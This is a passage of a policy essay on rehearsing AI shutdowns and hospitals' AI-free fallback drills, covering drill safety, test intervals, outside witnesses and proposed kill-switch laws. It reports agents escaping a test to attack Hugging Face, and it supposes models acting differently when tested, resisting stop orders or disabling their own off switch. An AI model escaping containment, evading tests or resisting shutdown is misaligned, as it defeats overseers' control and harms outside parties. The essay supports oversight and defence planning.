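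IMO's *Guidelines on Safety During Abandon Ship Drills Using Lifeboats* (2017) recommend lowering and raising the boat empty first, then with only the people needed to operate it aboard. Organisers may leave out parts of a drill that carry unnecessary risk. Compulsory standards for maintaining and testing the equipment have also applied since 2020. IMO's *Prevention of accidents involving lifeboats* gives no accident figures, so it is not evidence that the changes saved lives.

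Hospital staff can practise safely by ranking copies of old patient records, much as a ship's crew can practise by lowering an empty lifeboat. After each live test, somebody should check that staff have put everything back, including any alarms they silenced and accounts they blocked. People also practise less when they think drills are unsafe. MAIB began its review partly because it had heard that some people no longer thought lifeboat drills were safe, and crews who avoid drills lose the skill. Nurses who saw a patient hurt in an AI-free shift would probably resist the next one.

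### Exercises mistaken for real attacks

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely warned of a Soviet attack. Press reports, based on Pentagon briefings, said an employee had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, calls this a distortion and says the cause was software that simulated an attack. GAO wrote that test data was "inadvertently injected" into the live system, which fits either account.

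The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that this and later false warnings led American bomber and missile forces to take alert actions. Soviet leaders complained to Washington of "extreme danger". The complaint is weak evidence of how frightened they were, but it shows that one country's testing error can concern another. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It blamed lax test procedures and a faulty 46-cent chip, and put the cost of the repairs at over $16 million.

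At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a false alarm when it meant to hold an internal missile drill. The message read: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." According to Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert*, the first official denial took 13 minutes and the confusion lasted 38 minutes.

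The US communications regulator, the FCC, found that other officers had heard the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" in the drill's recorded message, but the officer at the terminal told the agency that the threat had seemed real. The software offered templates for live and test alerts, then displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked "yes".

At first the FCC could not interview the officer, so it left open whether the officer knew about the drill and clicked by mistake. In its final report, the FCC accepted that the officer believed the attack was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The two mistakes need different safeguards. A training terminal with no connection to the public would have made a slip harmless. But someone who believes that missiles are coming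 will use the live terminal on purpose, and only a clearer drill announcement or a second person's approval could prevent the false alert.

Next TV's *FCC* reports that Hawaii had no plan for correcting a false alarm. The phrase "This is not a drill" is useful only if people never hear it in an exercise, and the FCC advised emergency workers to stop saying it during drills, according to WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018).

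An AI-free day could start a similar rumour. A patient who hears that the hospital has switched off its AI might conclude that a national halt has begun and withdraw all their savings. The organisers should write the denial before the test, choose who may send it, and practise until they can send it within five minutes.

### A test that reached an outside company

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also began as a test, which the barriers around OpenAI's agents failed to contain. Homeland Security News Wire reports that an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

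Organisers of an AI halt drill may need sealed test systems, for example to stage dangerous behaviour for a company's monitors or to hide faults in copies of models. They shouldn't rely only on barriers inside the test system. Somebody outside should watch its connections and be able to cut them, and the passwords inside should not work anywhere else. The organisers should use a harmless program that imitates a runaway agent wherever that is enough for the drill.

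### A checklist for the regional AI-free day

On the regional AI-free day, the hospitals, the ambulance service and their main suppliers would all work without AI for 12 hours. The rules in the right-hand column are suggestions, and the numbers are invented.

| Safeguard | Case behind it | Rule for the day |
|---|---|---|
| A safety officer with power to stop | Chernobyl | One at each site and one for the region. None of them helps to run the test, and none needs permission to stop it |
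| Abort rules with numbers | Chernobyl | The officers may stop earlier than the rules require but may never waive them |
| Separate test and live alert channels | NORAD, Hawaii | Test messages go through accounts that cannot reach the public |
| Exercise markings | Hawaii | Every test message begins and ends with "exercise", and the incoming shift confirms in writing that it knows about the test |
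| A cap on the share of service interrupted | ING | No more patients than neighbouring regions could help with if the test failed |
| A tested way back | ING, Hawaii | Staff have restarted each AI system before and know how long it takes |
| Notice to neighbours and rivals | Hugging Face, NORAD | Neighbouring hospitals, AI providers and the police know in advance whom to call |

An abort rule has to allow for the time it takes to stop the test. Suppose two more patients arrive each hour than the nurses can rank with the printed scale, and the hospital's doctors decide that no more than eight may wait unranked. Restarting and checking the triage model takes two hours, during which four more patients will join the queue, so the safety officer has to stop the test when four are waiting (8 − 2 × 2). If a standby nurse could arrive in half an hour and clear the queue, the limit could rise to seven.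 A hospital has to time its restart before it can set this limit.

The officer also stops the test, with no calculation needed, if a mistake in the fallback seriously harms a patient, if a large accident sends casualties to the region, or if a neighbouring hospital closes its emergency department. The other hospitals may continue when one stops, but if a second stops within the hour, the regional officer ends the test everywhere because the two stoppages may share a cause.

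Limits can also be too strict. Before the test, the hospital should check its records to see how often ordinary days with AI would have crossed each limit. A limit that would have been crossed one day in five will end many tests for no reason, and staff will learn to ignore it.

The cap on the test's size depends on how many patients neighbouring hospitals can take. Say the region's hospitals treat 1,200 emergency patients a day, and hospitals outside it could take 300 more. If the planners fear that treatment could fall by 30% without AI, a test of the whole region might leave 360 patients a day needing help elsewhere, 60 too many. The first test should include hospitals that together treat at most 1,000 patients a day, since 30% of 1,000 is 300. The rest can join after the planners have measured how far treatment really falls.

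A government planning a national drill would also need to notify other governments, including hostile ones. If a country's ministries suddenly staffed their emergency centres at night while its AI systems shut down, a rival might suspect an attack or preparations for one. The government could say beforehand which systems will be shut down and for how long, and keep a tested telephone line open throughout.

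### An attacker who chooses the day

Advance notice of a drill also helps anyone who wants to attack the region while its staff are busy and its AI is off. None of the cases above involved an outsider timing an attack to coincide with a test, so they don't show how likely this is.

The organisers can limit the risk by controlling who knows the date. They could tell the public only the month. Neighbouring hospitals, the police and the AI providers would need the exact day, so the organisers should tell named people there and ask them to keep it secret. A regional test will involve a long list of such people, so the organisers should assume that the date may leak.

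They should therefore leave AI that detects cyberattacks running at first. This makes the test less realistic, since the region might also lose that protection in a halt. The security team can practice working without it separately, on a copy of the network that no patient depends on.

An attack has to be one of the abort conditions, but if suspicion alone were enough, an attacker could end every drill with a single threatening email. The rule could instead require evidence that somebody has broken into or disabled a system. If there is such evidence, the officers stop the test and turn the AI back on, unless the attacker may have reached the AI systems. In that case the hospital stays on its fallbacks and treats the situation as a real emergency.

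Attackers could also pose as the organisers and tell a ward to switch off something outside the test. Staff should confirm every unexpected instruction by calling a number they already have, as providers would with a stop order. Staff may also mistake a real attack for part of the exercise, which is just as dangerous. Organisers could reserve "This is not a drill" for real emergencies, but an attacker could say it too, so staff should still call to confirm.

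## Decide how often to drill and what it may cost

A safe live test needs safety officers, standby nurses and a rehearsed plan for returning to normal operation, so the imaginary hospital can't afford to test every fallback every week. If it tests too rarely, a fallback may be broken without anyone knowing when a halt comes. Engineers who maintain standby equipment have formulas for balancing the cost of testing against this risk, and the hospital can put its own numbers into them.

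### How much of the time a fallback is broken

If hidden faults, such as an expired licence, arise at an average rate of λ per year after a fallback passes a test, the chance that at least one has arisen after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. A λ of 0.25 means about one fault every four years. While λt is small, the chance is close to λt, so it rises almost in a straight line from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, where T is the test interval in years. Its average over the interval is about λT/2.

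Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, a study for the US nuclear regulator, get the same result from how long a fault stays hidden. A fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between two tests, so it stays hidden for T/2 on average. Multiplying that by the chance of a fault, λT, and dividing by the interval T gives λT/2 again. Zio (2024), in *Availability*, stresses that λT/2 is an average share of time, not a probability. But if a halt is equally likely on any day, it is also the chance that the fallback is broken when the halt comes.

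When λT is larger, the exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). With λ = 0.25 and yearly tests, the short formula gives 12.5% and the exact one 11.5%. The last column of the table assumes that the hospital has 20 fallbacks that break independently and tests them at different times of the year.

| Test interval | Share of time one fallback is broken | Share of time all 20 work |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 11.5% | 9% |
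| Three months | 3.1% | 54% |
| A month | 1.0% | 81% |

If the hospital instead tested all 20 on the same day each year, all 20 would be working at once about 20% of the time, mostly soon after the test. The chance that all 20 worked would fall to 29% after three months and to below 1% by the eve of the next test. Faults with a shared cause, such as one supplier's failure, would make it more common for all 20 to work, but when any were broken, several would tend to be broken at once.

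These figures are too optimistic if the test misses some faults. A test's coverage is the share of hidden faults it can find. Full coverage is often impractical. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* gives the example of starting a fire on an offshore platform to test its fire detectors. Faults the test can't find stay hidden until a complete overhaul or a real emergency.

Suppose the hospital's monthly check finds 70% of faults and only a full live test finds the other 30%. With monthly checks and a live test every five years, the fallback is broken about 17% of the time, which is worse than with one live test a year and no monthly checks. With monthly checks and a live test every year, it is broken about 4% of the time, and all 20 fallbacks are working at once 41% of the time. Checking phone numbers more often would hardly improve this, because most of the remaining faults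 are ones the check can't find.

### The cheapest interval

Say a test costs C, the yearly chance of a halt is h, and the hospital loses L if a halt comes while the fallback is broken. Tests cost C/T a year. The expected loss from a broken fallback is h × (λT/2) × L a year. A longer interval reduces the first cost and raises the second, and their sum is lowest when they are equal. Solving for T gives the cheapest interval:

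T = √(2C/(λhL))

All the numbers in this example are invented. A live test of the drug-ordering fallback costs $20,000, λ is 0.25, and a failure during a halt would cost $20 million, including harm to patients.

| Yearly chance of a halt | Cheapest interval | Yearly cost of tests and expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 34 months | $14,000 |
| 1% | 11 months | $45,000 |
| 10% | 3.4 months | $141,000 |

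A hundredfold change in h changes the interval tenfold, because of the square root. (For the 0.1% row, λT is no longer small, and the exact formula puts the cheapest interval closer to four years.)

The cost of a test should include the harm it may do. If each live test has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an injury that the hospital values at $5 million, C rises to $25,000, and the cheapest interval at h = 1% becomes a year.

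### Tests that damage what they test

Nuclear plant operators learned in the 1970s and 1980s that frequent testing can wear out a backup. In tests, their emergency diesel generators had to reach full speed within 10 to 12 seconds and full load within 30 to 45 seconds, often without being warmed up or oiled first. These time limits were set for a rare accident, the break of a large cooling pipe.

In December 1983, the regulator, NRC, told plants in *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* (1983) that it shared the industry's worry about fast cold starts but needed more information before deciding whether to reduce them. Seven months later, its *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984) stated that these tests caused "premature diesel engine degradation" and asked every plant how it would run fewer of them. Plants then needed only one fast cold start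 every 184 days. They still ran the other monthly tests but could warm and oil the engine first.

*Results of Diesel Generator Aging Study* (Beckjord, 1989) later supported the decision. The study examined 1,984 generator failures from 1965 to 1984 and attributed 27% to vibration, sudden heating and extreme loads, the largest group of causes. Fast starts did not cause all of these failures, since an engine vibrates whenever it runs. Failures also became more common after routine overhauls, so the study advised against taking an engine apart merely to inspect it. The regulator's next guide dropped cold fast starts altogether.

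According to NRC's *Item B-56*, generators had started on about 94% of attempts, while the goal for new plants was 99%. By the time of the new guide, reliability across the industry was 98%, though better maintenance and repairs probably explain part of the gain.

Kim and colleagues modelled when the wear from testing a diesel generator outweighs the benefit of finding faults. This happens after 61 monthly tests, or about five years without an overhaul, and after 111 quarterly tests, or about 28 years. But the total risk after 28 years of quarterly tests is 3.1 times as high as after five years of monthly tests, partly because faults stay hidden longer between quarterly tests. The researchers took their wear figures from several earlier studies, so the results may not fit any particular engine.

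A test can also cause the kind of emergency the equipment is meant to prevent. At some reactors, staff regularly close the main steam valves partway to check that they move, and a mistake can close a valve completely and force the reactor to shut down. Kim, Martorell and colleagues, in *Risk Effectiveness Evaluation of Surveillance Testing*, calculated that testing the valves more often than every 50 days adds more risk than it removes. At least one plant was testing them every two weeks.

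Staff can leave a software fallback in the wrong state after a test, even though testing doesn't wear it out as it would an engine. If 2% of tests leave a fallback broken until the next test, it will be broken at least 2% of the time however often the hospital tests it. In the monthly example, the share of time when all 20 fallbacks work would drop from 81% to 54%. The hospital could recover most of this loss by having a second person check each fallback after its test, which costs far less than testing more often.

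The nuclear experience supports gentler tests more strongly than rarer ones. The regulator reviewed all the tests that plants ran while producing power and concluded in NRC's *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements* (1993) that less testing could improve safety and free up staff, but that only a small fraction of the test intervals needed lengthening. Beckjord's letter recommends slower starts, with staff recording about 50 readings three times during each test. Staff who only counted failed starts could take a year or more to detect a fall in reliability from 98% to 92%. The hospital can likewise record how long each step of a drill takes, so that it notices a fallback getting slower before it fails.

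### What drills cost

Public accounts of national exercises usually give the number of participants but not the budget, so planners have to estimate costs from staff time. At Johns Hopkins, about 630 people took part in the simulated computer outage. If each spent one day on it, at a hypothetical cost to the hospital of $600 a day, the event took about $380,000 of staff time. That figure excludes more than four months of preparation.

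Rehearsing a stop order takes fewer people, but they are expensive. *How much does an outage cost?*, a guide from the software-testing company Antithesis, puts the full cost of an engineer at about $1,300 a day. A one-day drill with ten engineers at each of ten AI providers would cost about $130,000, which is small compared with the loss a failed order could cause.

The US nuclear regulator has published a complete calculation of this kind for diesel generators, though for a programme of repairs and better upkeep. It expected the programme to cost $47.1 million, nearly all of it paid by the plants. It estimated the benefit at $30 million by multiplying the cost of losing a plant, about $3 billion, by the expected reduction in accidents. The programme wasn't worth it on money alone, but the regulator still gave it high priority, mainly because it would greatly reduce the public's expected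 exposure to radiation. A hospital that counted only its own money when estimating L would test its fallbacks too rarely.

### What a day without AI would cost

No published estimate of the cost of a national AI halt seems to exist, and estimates for other outages vary with the method. The simplest method values the time that AI saves. In a hypothetical country with 100 million workers, suppose 11% use AI at work, as in the US estimate based on Census data. If AI saves each of them an hour a day worth $40, a day without it costs $440 million. This is probably too low for essential services because it assumes that the work still gets done, only more slowly, whereas a hospital with two coordinators for work that needs six may be unable to finish it.

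Another method is to add up the business lost during an outage. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, did this with a partner for the failure of one of the three largest cloud providers. Cranford's *Cloud failure could cost U.S. economy $15 billion, says report* puts the cost at $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion for an outage of three to six days, or roughly $2.4 billion a day. For Britain, the Cyber Monitoring Centre and Parametrix estimated £650 million to £1 billion for one day without major Amazon or Microsoft cloud regions, according to Okoone. An AI halt would leave most cloud services running but would hit every AI provider at once, so it could cost less or more than these outages.

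Surveys of managers are a third source. According to Frontier Enterprise, Oxford Economics and Splunk, a software company that sells tools for preventing outages, surveyed 2,000 executives and estimated that downtime costs the world's 2,000 largest companies $400 billion a year. Robinson (2024) acknowledges in *Airport chaos, a software glitch, and the cost of downtime* that managers may find such costs hard to judge, since many are hidden in daily operations and dealings with customers.

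Even after an outage has happened, estimates of its cost can differ about a hundredfold. Estimates for one failure at Amazon's cloud service ranged from $75 million an hour to hundreds of billions of dollars in total, according to PC Gamer.

The loss would be far larger if an AI halt brought down the power grid. Lloyd's imagined a cyberattack that left 93 million people without power across 15 American states, including everyone in New York City. Fortune (2015) reports a cost of $243 billion for the milder version, which lasted about four days, and $1 trillion for the worse one. With a loss of $243 billion, λ of 0.25 and a 1% yearly chance of a halt, even a $50 million drill would be worth holding about every five months. Few fallbacks for AI protect against a loss that large, so a planner should first establish whether the power company would fail without AI.

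### Nobody knows the chance of a halt

Nobody can calculate h, because there are no past halts to count. A critic could fairly say that the formula turns a guess into a number of months that looks precise.

The formula still helps, because moderate errors in h cost little. If the true chance is four times the guess, the hospital spends 25% more than the minimum, and if it is ten times the guess, 74% more. Guessing too low costs much more than guessing too high. If the hospital plans for 1% and the truth is 10%, it loses about $105,000 a year compared with the best interval, but if the truth is 0.1%, it loses only about $10,000.

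The hospital should therefore use the average of the chances it considers plausible, not the middle one. If it thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely, the average is 3.7%, and the cheapest interval is between five and six months. Using the middle guess of 1% would give 11 months.

Planners should also count events other than a halt that would make them need the fallback. If the hospital's AI supplier has an outage every other year, and a broken fallback would then cost $100,000, this adds $50,000 to hL, which was $200,000 at h = 1%. The cheapest interval between drills then falls from 11 months to under ten.

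A planner who doesn't want to guess h or put a price on a patient's life can instead limit the share of time the fallback may be broken. *Availability Analysis of Standby Safety Installations in Nuclear Facilities via Renewal Theory* describes work by Vaurio that finds the cheapest test schedule with or without such a limit. If the hospital accepts a fallback that is broken 2% of the time, setting λT/2 = 0.02 means testing about every two months.

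### The public may lose patience

Residents might accept one AI-free day but resent the fifth. Staff might also resent frequent drills, which add to their work. The hospital can reduce the burden by finding most faults with small tests that patients never notice, and holding large tests only to find the rest.

Engineers use partial tests for similar reasons. *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) notes that full tests often stop production and can be dangerous or destroy the equipment, so operators may turn a safety valve only a quarter of the way. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) gives an example in which spacing the same number of partial tests unevenly between two full tests cut the average chance of failure by about 10%.

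The formula for the cheapest interval can be applied to each kind of test separately. Suppose a desk check, in which staff log in to the old program and call the wholesaler, costs $500 and finds 70% of the faults, while a live shift costs $20,000 and finds the other 30%.

| Test | Faults only it has to catch | Cheapest interval if h is 1% | Cheapest interval if h is 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk check | 70% | Two months | One month |
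| Live shift | 30% | 20 months | Ten months |

Desk checks and live shifts together cost about a third less than live shifts alone, counting both the tests and the expected losses, and patients go through a live test about half as often. The saving depends on the 70% figure, which the hospital can check by recording how many of the faults found in live shifts should have been caught by an earlier desk check.

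Regulators can also let organizations with good results drill less often. After 1995 the US regulator let nuclear plants with good records do a costly leak test once in ten years instead of three times, and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, later judged that extending the interval to 15 years would add little risk. A health regulator could do the same for hospitals, but it should shorten the interval again when a hospital changes its AI supplier, because a good record with the old system is weak evidence about the new one.

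### A halt may come to seem routine

If a country practises switching off its AI every year, officials might become more likely to order a real halt for a minor problem. Even a slight increase in that chance could be costly. If a needless halt would cost $5 billion and regular drills raised its yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points, the drills' expected cost would rise by $5 million a year.

The other side of this objection is Gruetzemacher's argument that officials will act sooner if they know the harm is manageable. Drills would probably make both justified and unjustified halts more likely, but nobody has measured by how much. Whether that is good depends on whether officials are now more likely to halt AI too late or too readily.

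Small tests avoid most of the problem because no minister practises giving a stop order in them, as when a pharmacist phones in an order by hand. Officials would take part only in the rare large drills, and the organisers can use each of those to remind them of the harm and expense of a halt by giving them the count of delayed treatments, errors and overtime, scaled up to a week. The government should also write down in advance what evidence would justify a halt, and drills should include cases where the right decision is to refuse one.

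## Have outsiders witness the tests and follow up the findings

If regulators let hospitals with good records drill less often, every hospital has a reason to make its record look good. Managers can do this without lying, by choosing an easy day or not reporting a fault that staff fixed during the test. Regulators can trust a test more if someone independent of the hospital watches and records what happens.

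### Who checks American nuclear plants

The United States has had outsiders witness emergency exercises at its nuclear plants since the accident at Three Mile Island. Every two years, each plant's staff respond to a simulated accident together with state and local authorities. The plant's owner writes the scenario but must send it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at least 60 days in advance, so that federal staff can object if it is too easy.

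Two federal agencies then watch the drill. FEMA evaluators grade the state and local authorities, for example on how quickly they would warn residents. NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff and check whether the company's own review found the mistakes the inspectors saw. If inspectors at the imaginary hospital recorded 14 faults in an AI-free shift and the hospital's own report listed only nine of them, the five missing faults would be the most worrying result, because they would suggest that the hospital also overlooks faults when nobody is watching.

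If FEMA finds a fault serious enough to cast doubt on whether the authorities could protect residents, the authorities normally have 120 days to show in a new demonstration that they have fixed it. If the NRC finds a plant's emergency preparations inadequate and nobody corrects them within four months, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down. The GridEx reports repeatedly recommended better emergency communications, but no similar deadline or penalty applied.

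Participants usually know the date of these exercises long in advance, which is a weakness. Federal guidance from 1980 called for some exercises to be unannounced. The Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, has made surprise visits to them since 2006.

Even a surprise visit shows staff at their best, because they know inspectors are there. A 2017 study by Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena compared patients admitted during Joint Commission inspections with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the weeks before and after. About 7.0% of those admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% of the others. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff work more carefully when watched. Inspectors should therefore also check the hospital's records from days when they weren't there.

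A surprise AI-free shift would be dangerous, because the hospital needs time to bring in standby nurses. Inspectors can safely run smaller tests without warning. They could arrive at 3 a.m. and ask a nurse to rank ten old patient records with the printed scale, or ask the pharmacist to reach a person at the wholesaler.

### How missile officers cheated

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly tests. Some had texted answers to each other, and others had known and kept quiet. Investigators discovered the cheating by accident during a drug inquiry. They first suspected 34 officers, but within weeks the number passed 90, nearly half the base's launch officers.

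Most of the officers who cheated could probably have passed without cheating. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders looked at the scores when deciding on promotions, and many officers believed they needed 100%. As a result, the scores no longer showed who needed more training. Air Force leaders said the missiles had been safe throughout and pointed to other checks, including outside inspections. They may well have been right, but the monthly tests weren't evidence of it. The Air Force later made the tests pass-or-fail.

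A health regulator that published a league table of AI-free shifts would create the same pressure. It could instead publish only whether each hospital met its minimum and use the detailed figures to decide where to send trainers. Inspectors should bring the patient records for the triage test, so nobody can pass on the answers beforehand. If 30 hospitals all report a 12-hour shift with no triage errors, the regulator should look more closely, because the most likely explanation is that some of them didn't check.

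### What 59 clean tests show

A fallback that fails in 5% of tests would pass 59 independent tests in a row only about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). If it does pass 59 in a row, then either its failure rate is below 5% or something fairly unlikely has happened. Statisticians express this by saying that the failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. The same calculation works for other numbers of tests:

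| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the 5% limit from 59 to 93. Testers must therefore count every failure, even if they have found its cause. If they repair the fallback, they are testing a changed system and have to start counting again.

A hospital that holds one live test a year would need 59 years to reach the limit. If 59 hospitals each held one test, they could reach it in a year, but the result would describe the average hospital, and only if the regulator had chosen the 59 at random. One of them could still have a fallback that fails half the time.

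The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble a real halt. Announced tests break the second assumption. Suppose staff who know the date refresh their skills and update the phone list, so the fallback fails only 1% of announced tests but would fail 20% of the time on an ordinary day. It would have about a 55% chance of passing all 59 tests (0.99⁵⁹), and the regulator would then wrongly conclude that the failure rate was below 5%.

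The first assumption fails when the hospitals' results share a cause. If all 59 hospitals order drugs from the same wholesaler, and it keeps its telephone AI on during their tests, they can all pass and then all fail in a halt. Even if the wholesaler switched off its AI too, 59 hospitals phoning it on the same day would test it only once.

Tests of the stop order have another problem: an AI system might behave differently when it sees signs of a test. An agent could stop in 59 drills and still resist the real order. Testers can make drills harder to recognise by stopping agents in the middle of ordinary work, but the better safeguard is a shutdown that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as cutting off its servers and cancelling its passwords.

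### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion: known gaps that stayed open

In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe flu pandemic with more than 900 participants. The official report concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons, including some about care homes. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, after newspapers had obtained a copy.

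The public inquiry into Covid-19 later found that the government had completed only about a third of the 22 before the pandemic, partly because officials had moved to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Completing them all would not have been enough, because the country had planned mainly for flu, which the inquiry also criticised. The inquiry's first report, in 2024, recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and an action plan within six. It also called for an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and assess it.

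The American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. The US health department led it, and 12 states and many other federal and local bodies took part. In the scenario, a new flu virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and the country couldn't make enough protective equipment. Officials drafted their report in October 2019 and marked it not for release. Covid-19 reached the United States three months later, and hospitals ran short of masks and gowns.

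Cygnus is the stronger evidence that organisations leave known gaps open, because the British government had more than three years to close them. Three months was too short to build factories for protective equipment, but probably long enough to decide which agency was in charge.

After an AI-free shift, the regulator should keep each finding open until an outsider has tested the repair. Suppose the regional exercise produces 20 findings and the hospitals report 16 of them as fixed. If inspectors retest those 16 repairs and only 11 work, the region has closed 55% of its gaps, not the 80% reported. The regulator could also publish the number of overdue findings each quarter, without describing any of them, so that they aren't forgotten after a change of government or during a new crisis.

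### Britain's last-resort clause

Britain came closest to a legal duty to rehearse a shutdown in June 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12 (NC12) for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the support of 11 other MPs from several parties. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026) gives the text of the clause, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they run, if AI contributed to a security failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises to ensure that they could receive such an order safely and carry it out.

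A drill under this clause could cover most of the steps in carrying out a stop order. But NC12 did not set a test interval or require an independent witness. It also left out the users, so a data centre could pass every exercise while the hospitals that depend on it had no working fallback.

The Commons debated new clauses to the bill on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), and the bill went to the House of Lords the next day without NC12. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a wider version of the clause (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). It extended the exercises to large-scale providers of AI systems, with up to two years in prison for people who broke the rules, but still required nothing of the systems' users.

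The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). This is a fair objection to relying on a British switch to contain a dangerous foreign model, but not to holding exercises, because Britain can lose access to AI through someone else's decision, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June.

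On 12 October the government announced that it would explore strengthening the bill, partly to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, and would look at how organisations could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later the government proposed an amendment to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the government's new clause would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The bill was still before Parliament in late October. Inspectors with such powers could witness a company's shutdown drill, but nobody would have to hold one.

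### The American bill

Representative Ted Lieu introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the US Congress on 23 July 2026. The details below come from his 13 July draft, so the introduced text may differ slightly. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. They would have to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. After certain serious incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps.

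The bill is strongest on checking what happens after an order. The company must confirm that it has complied, and the government must then verify this through an audit, the system's own data, an on-site inspection or another technical review. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. But the draft doesn't require periodic tests, so a company might first fully test its off switch in a real emergency.

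The draft also appears to exempt failures in drills from reporting. A company must report an incident within 15 days, and a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction counts as one, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) If a model disabled its own off switch during a drill, the company would therefore not have to report it. One reason for the exemption is that companies would test less if every failure could bring an emergency order. Congress could instead require them to report failed shutdown tests in confidence, without giving the government power to act on the report alone.

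The exemption might even cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. A lawyer for the government could reply that the test ended when the agents reached an outside company, but the draft doesn't settle the question.

Users get slightly more attention than in Britain. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require a way to move work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. After considering both, the Secretary could still decide not to require anything.

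### California's recommendations

California has gone furthest towards independent tests, though it has not yet put them into practice. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts whether the state should require a kill switch and have outsiders continually verify that it works, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Turkish agency Anadolu.

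*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes recommendations under which companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court, unless a judge suspended it. Afterwards, the state's emergency office would investigate what happened and update its guidance.

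Press accounts differ on how much testing the report recommends. Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reports that independent technical bodies should test the shutdown procedures periodically, to check that models can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions only that developers should demonstrate that they can shut their models down, which might happen just once. Periodic tests fit Newsom's request, but only one newspaper reports them, so planners should treat that recommendation as probable rather than certain. None of these accounts mentions a duty to test whether hospitals or other users could cope without AI.

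| | Britain (Lords version) | United States (draft of H.R. 9917) | California (press accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular shutdown tests | Yes, interval not set | No | Yes, according to Al Bayan |
| Independent witness | Not required | Government checks, but only after a real order | Licensed independent bodies |
| Who sees the results | Not stated | The government; exempt from freedom-of-information laws | State regulators, without redactions |
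| Duty to test users' fallbacks | No | No | None reported |
| Status | Rejected by the government | Introduced in July 2026 | Not binding; needs new laws |

The simplest addition to any of the three would be a requirement that essential services test their fallbacks in front of outside witnesses. If existing law lets them, regulators of hospitals, banks and power companies could also require these tests without waiting for a law on kill switches.

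### Objections to outside witnesses

Auditors may go easy on companies they hope to work for again. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. California's experts suggest that the state could assign auditors itself, license them, and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence. In Britain, Lord Birt proposed barring companies that sell cyber-security audits from a register of approved software suppliers. Neither proposal would fully solve the problem, because few people understand these systems well and many of them have worked for an AI company or would like to.

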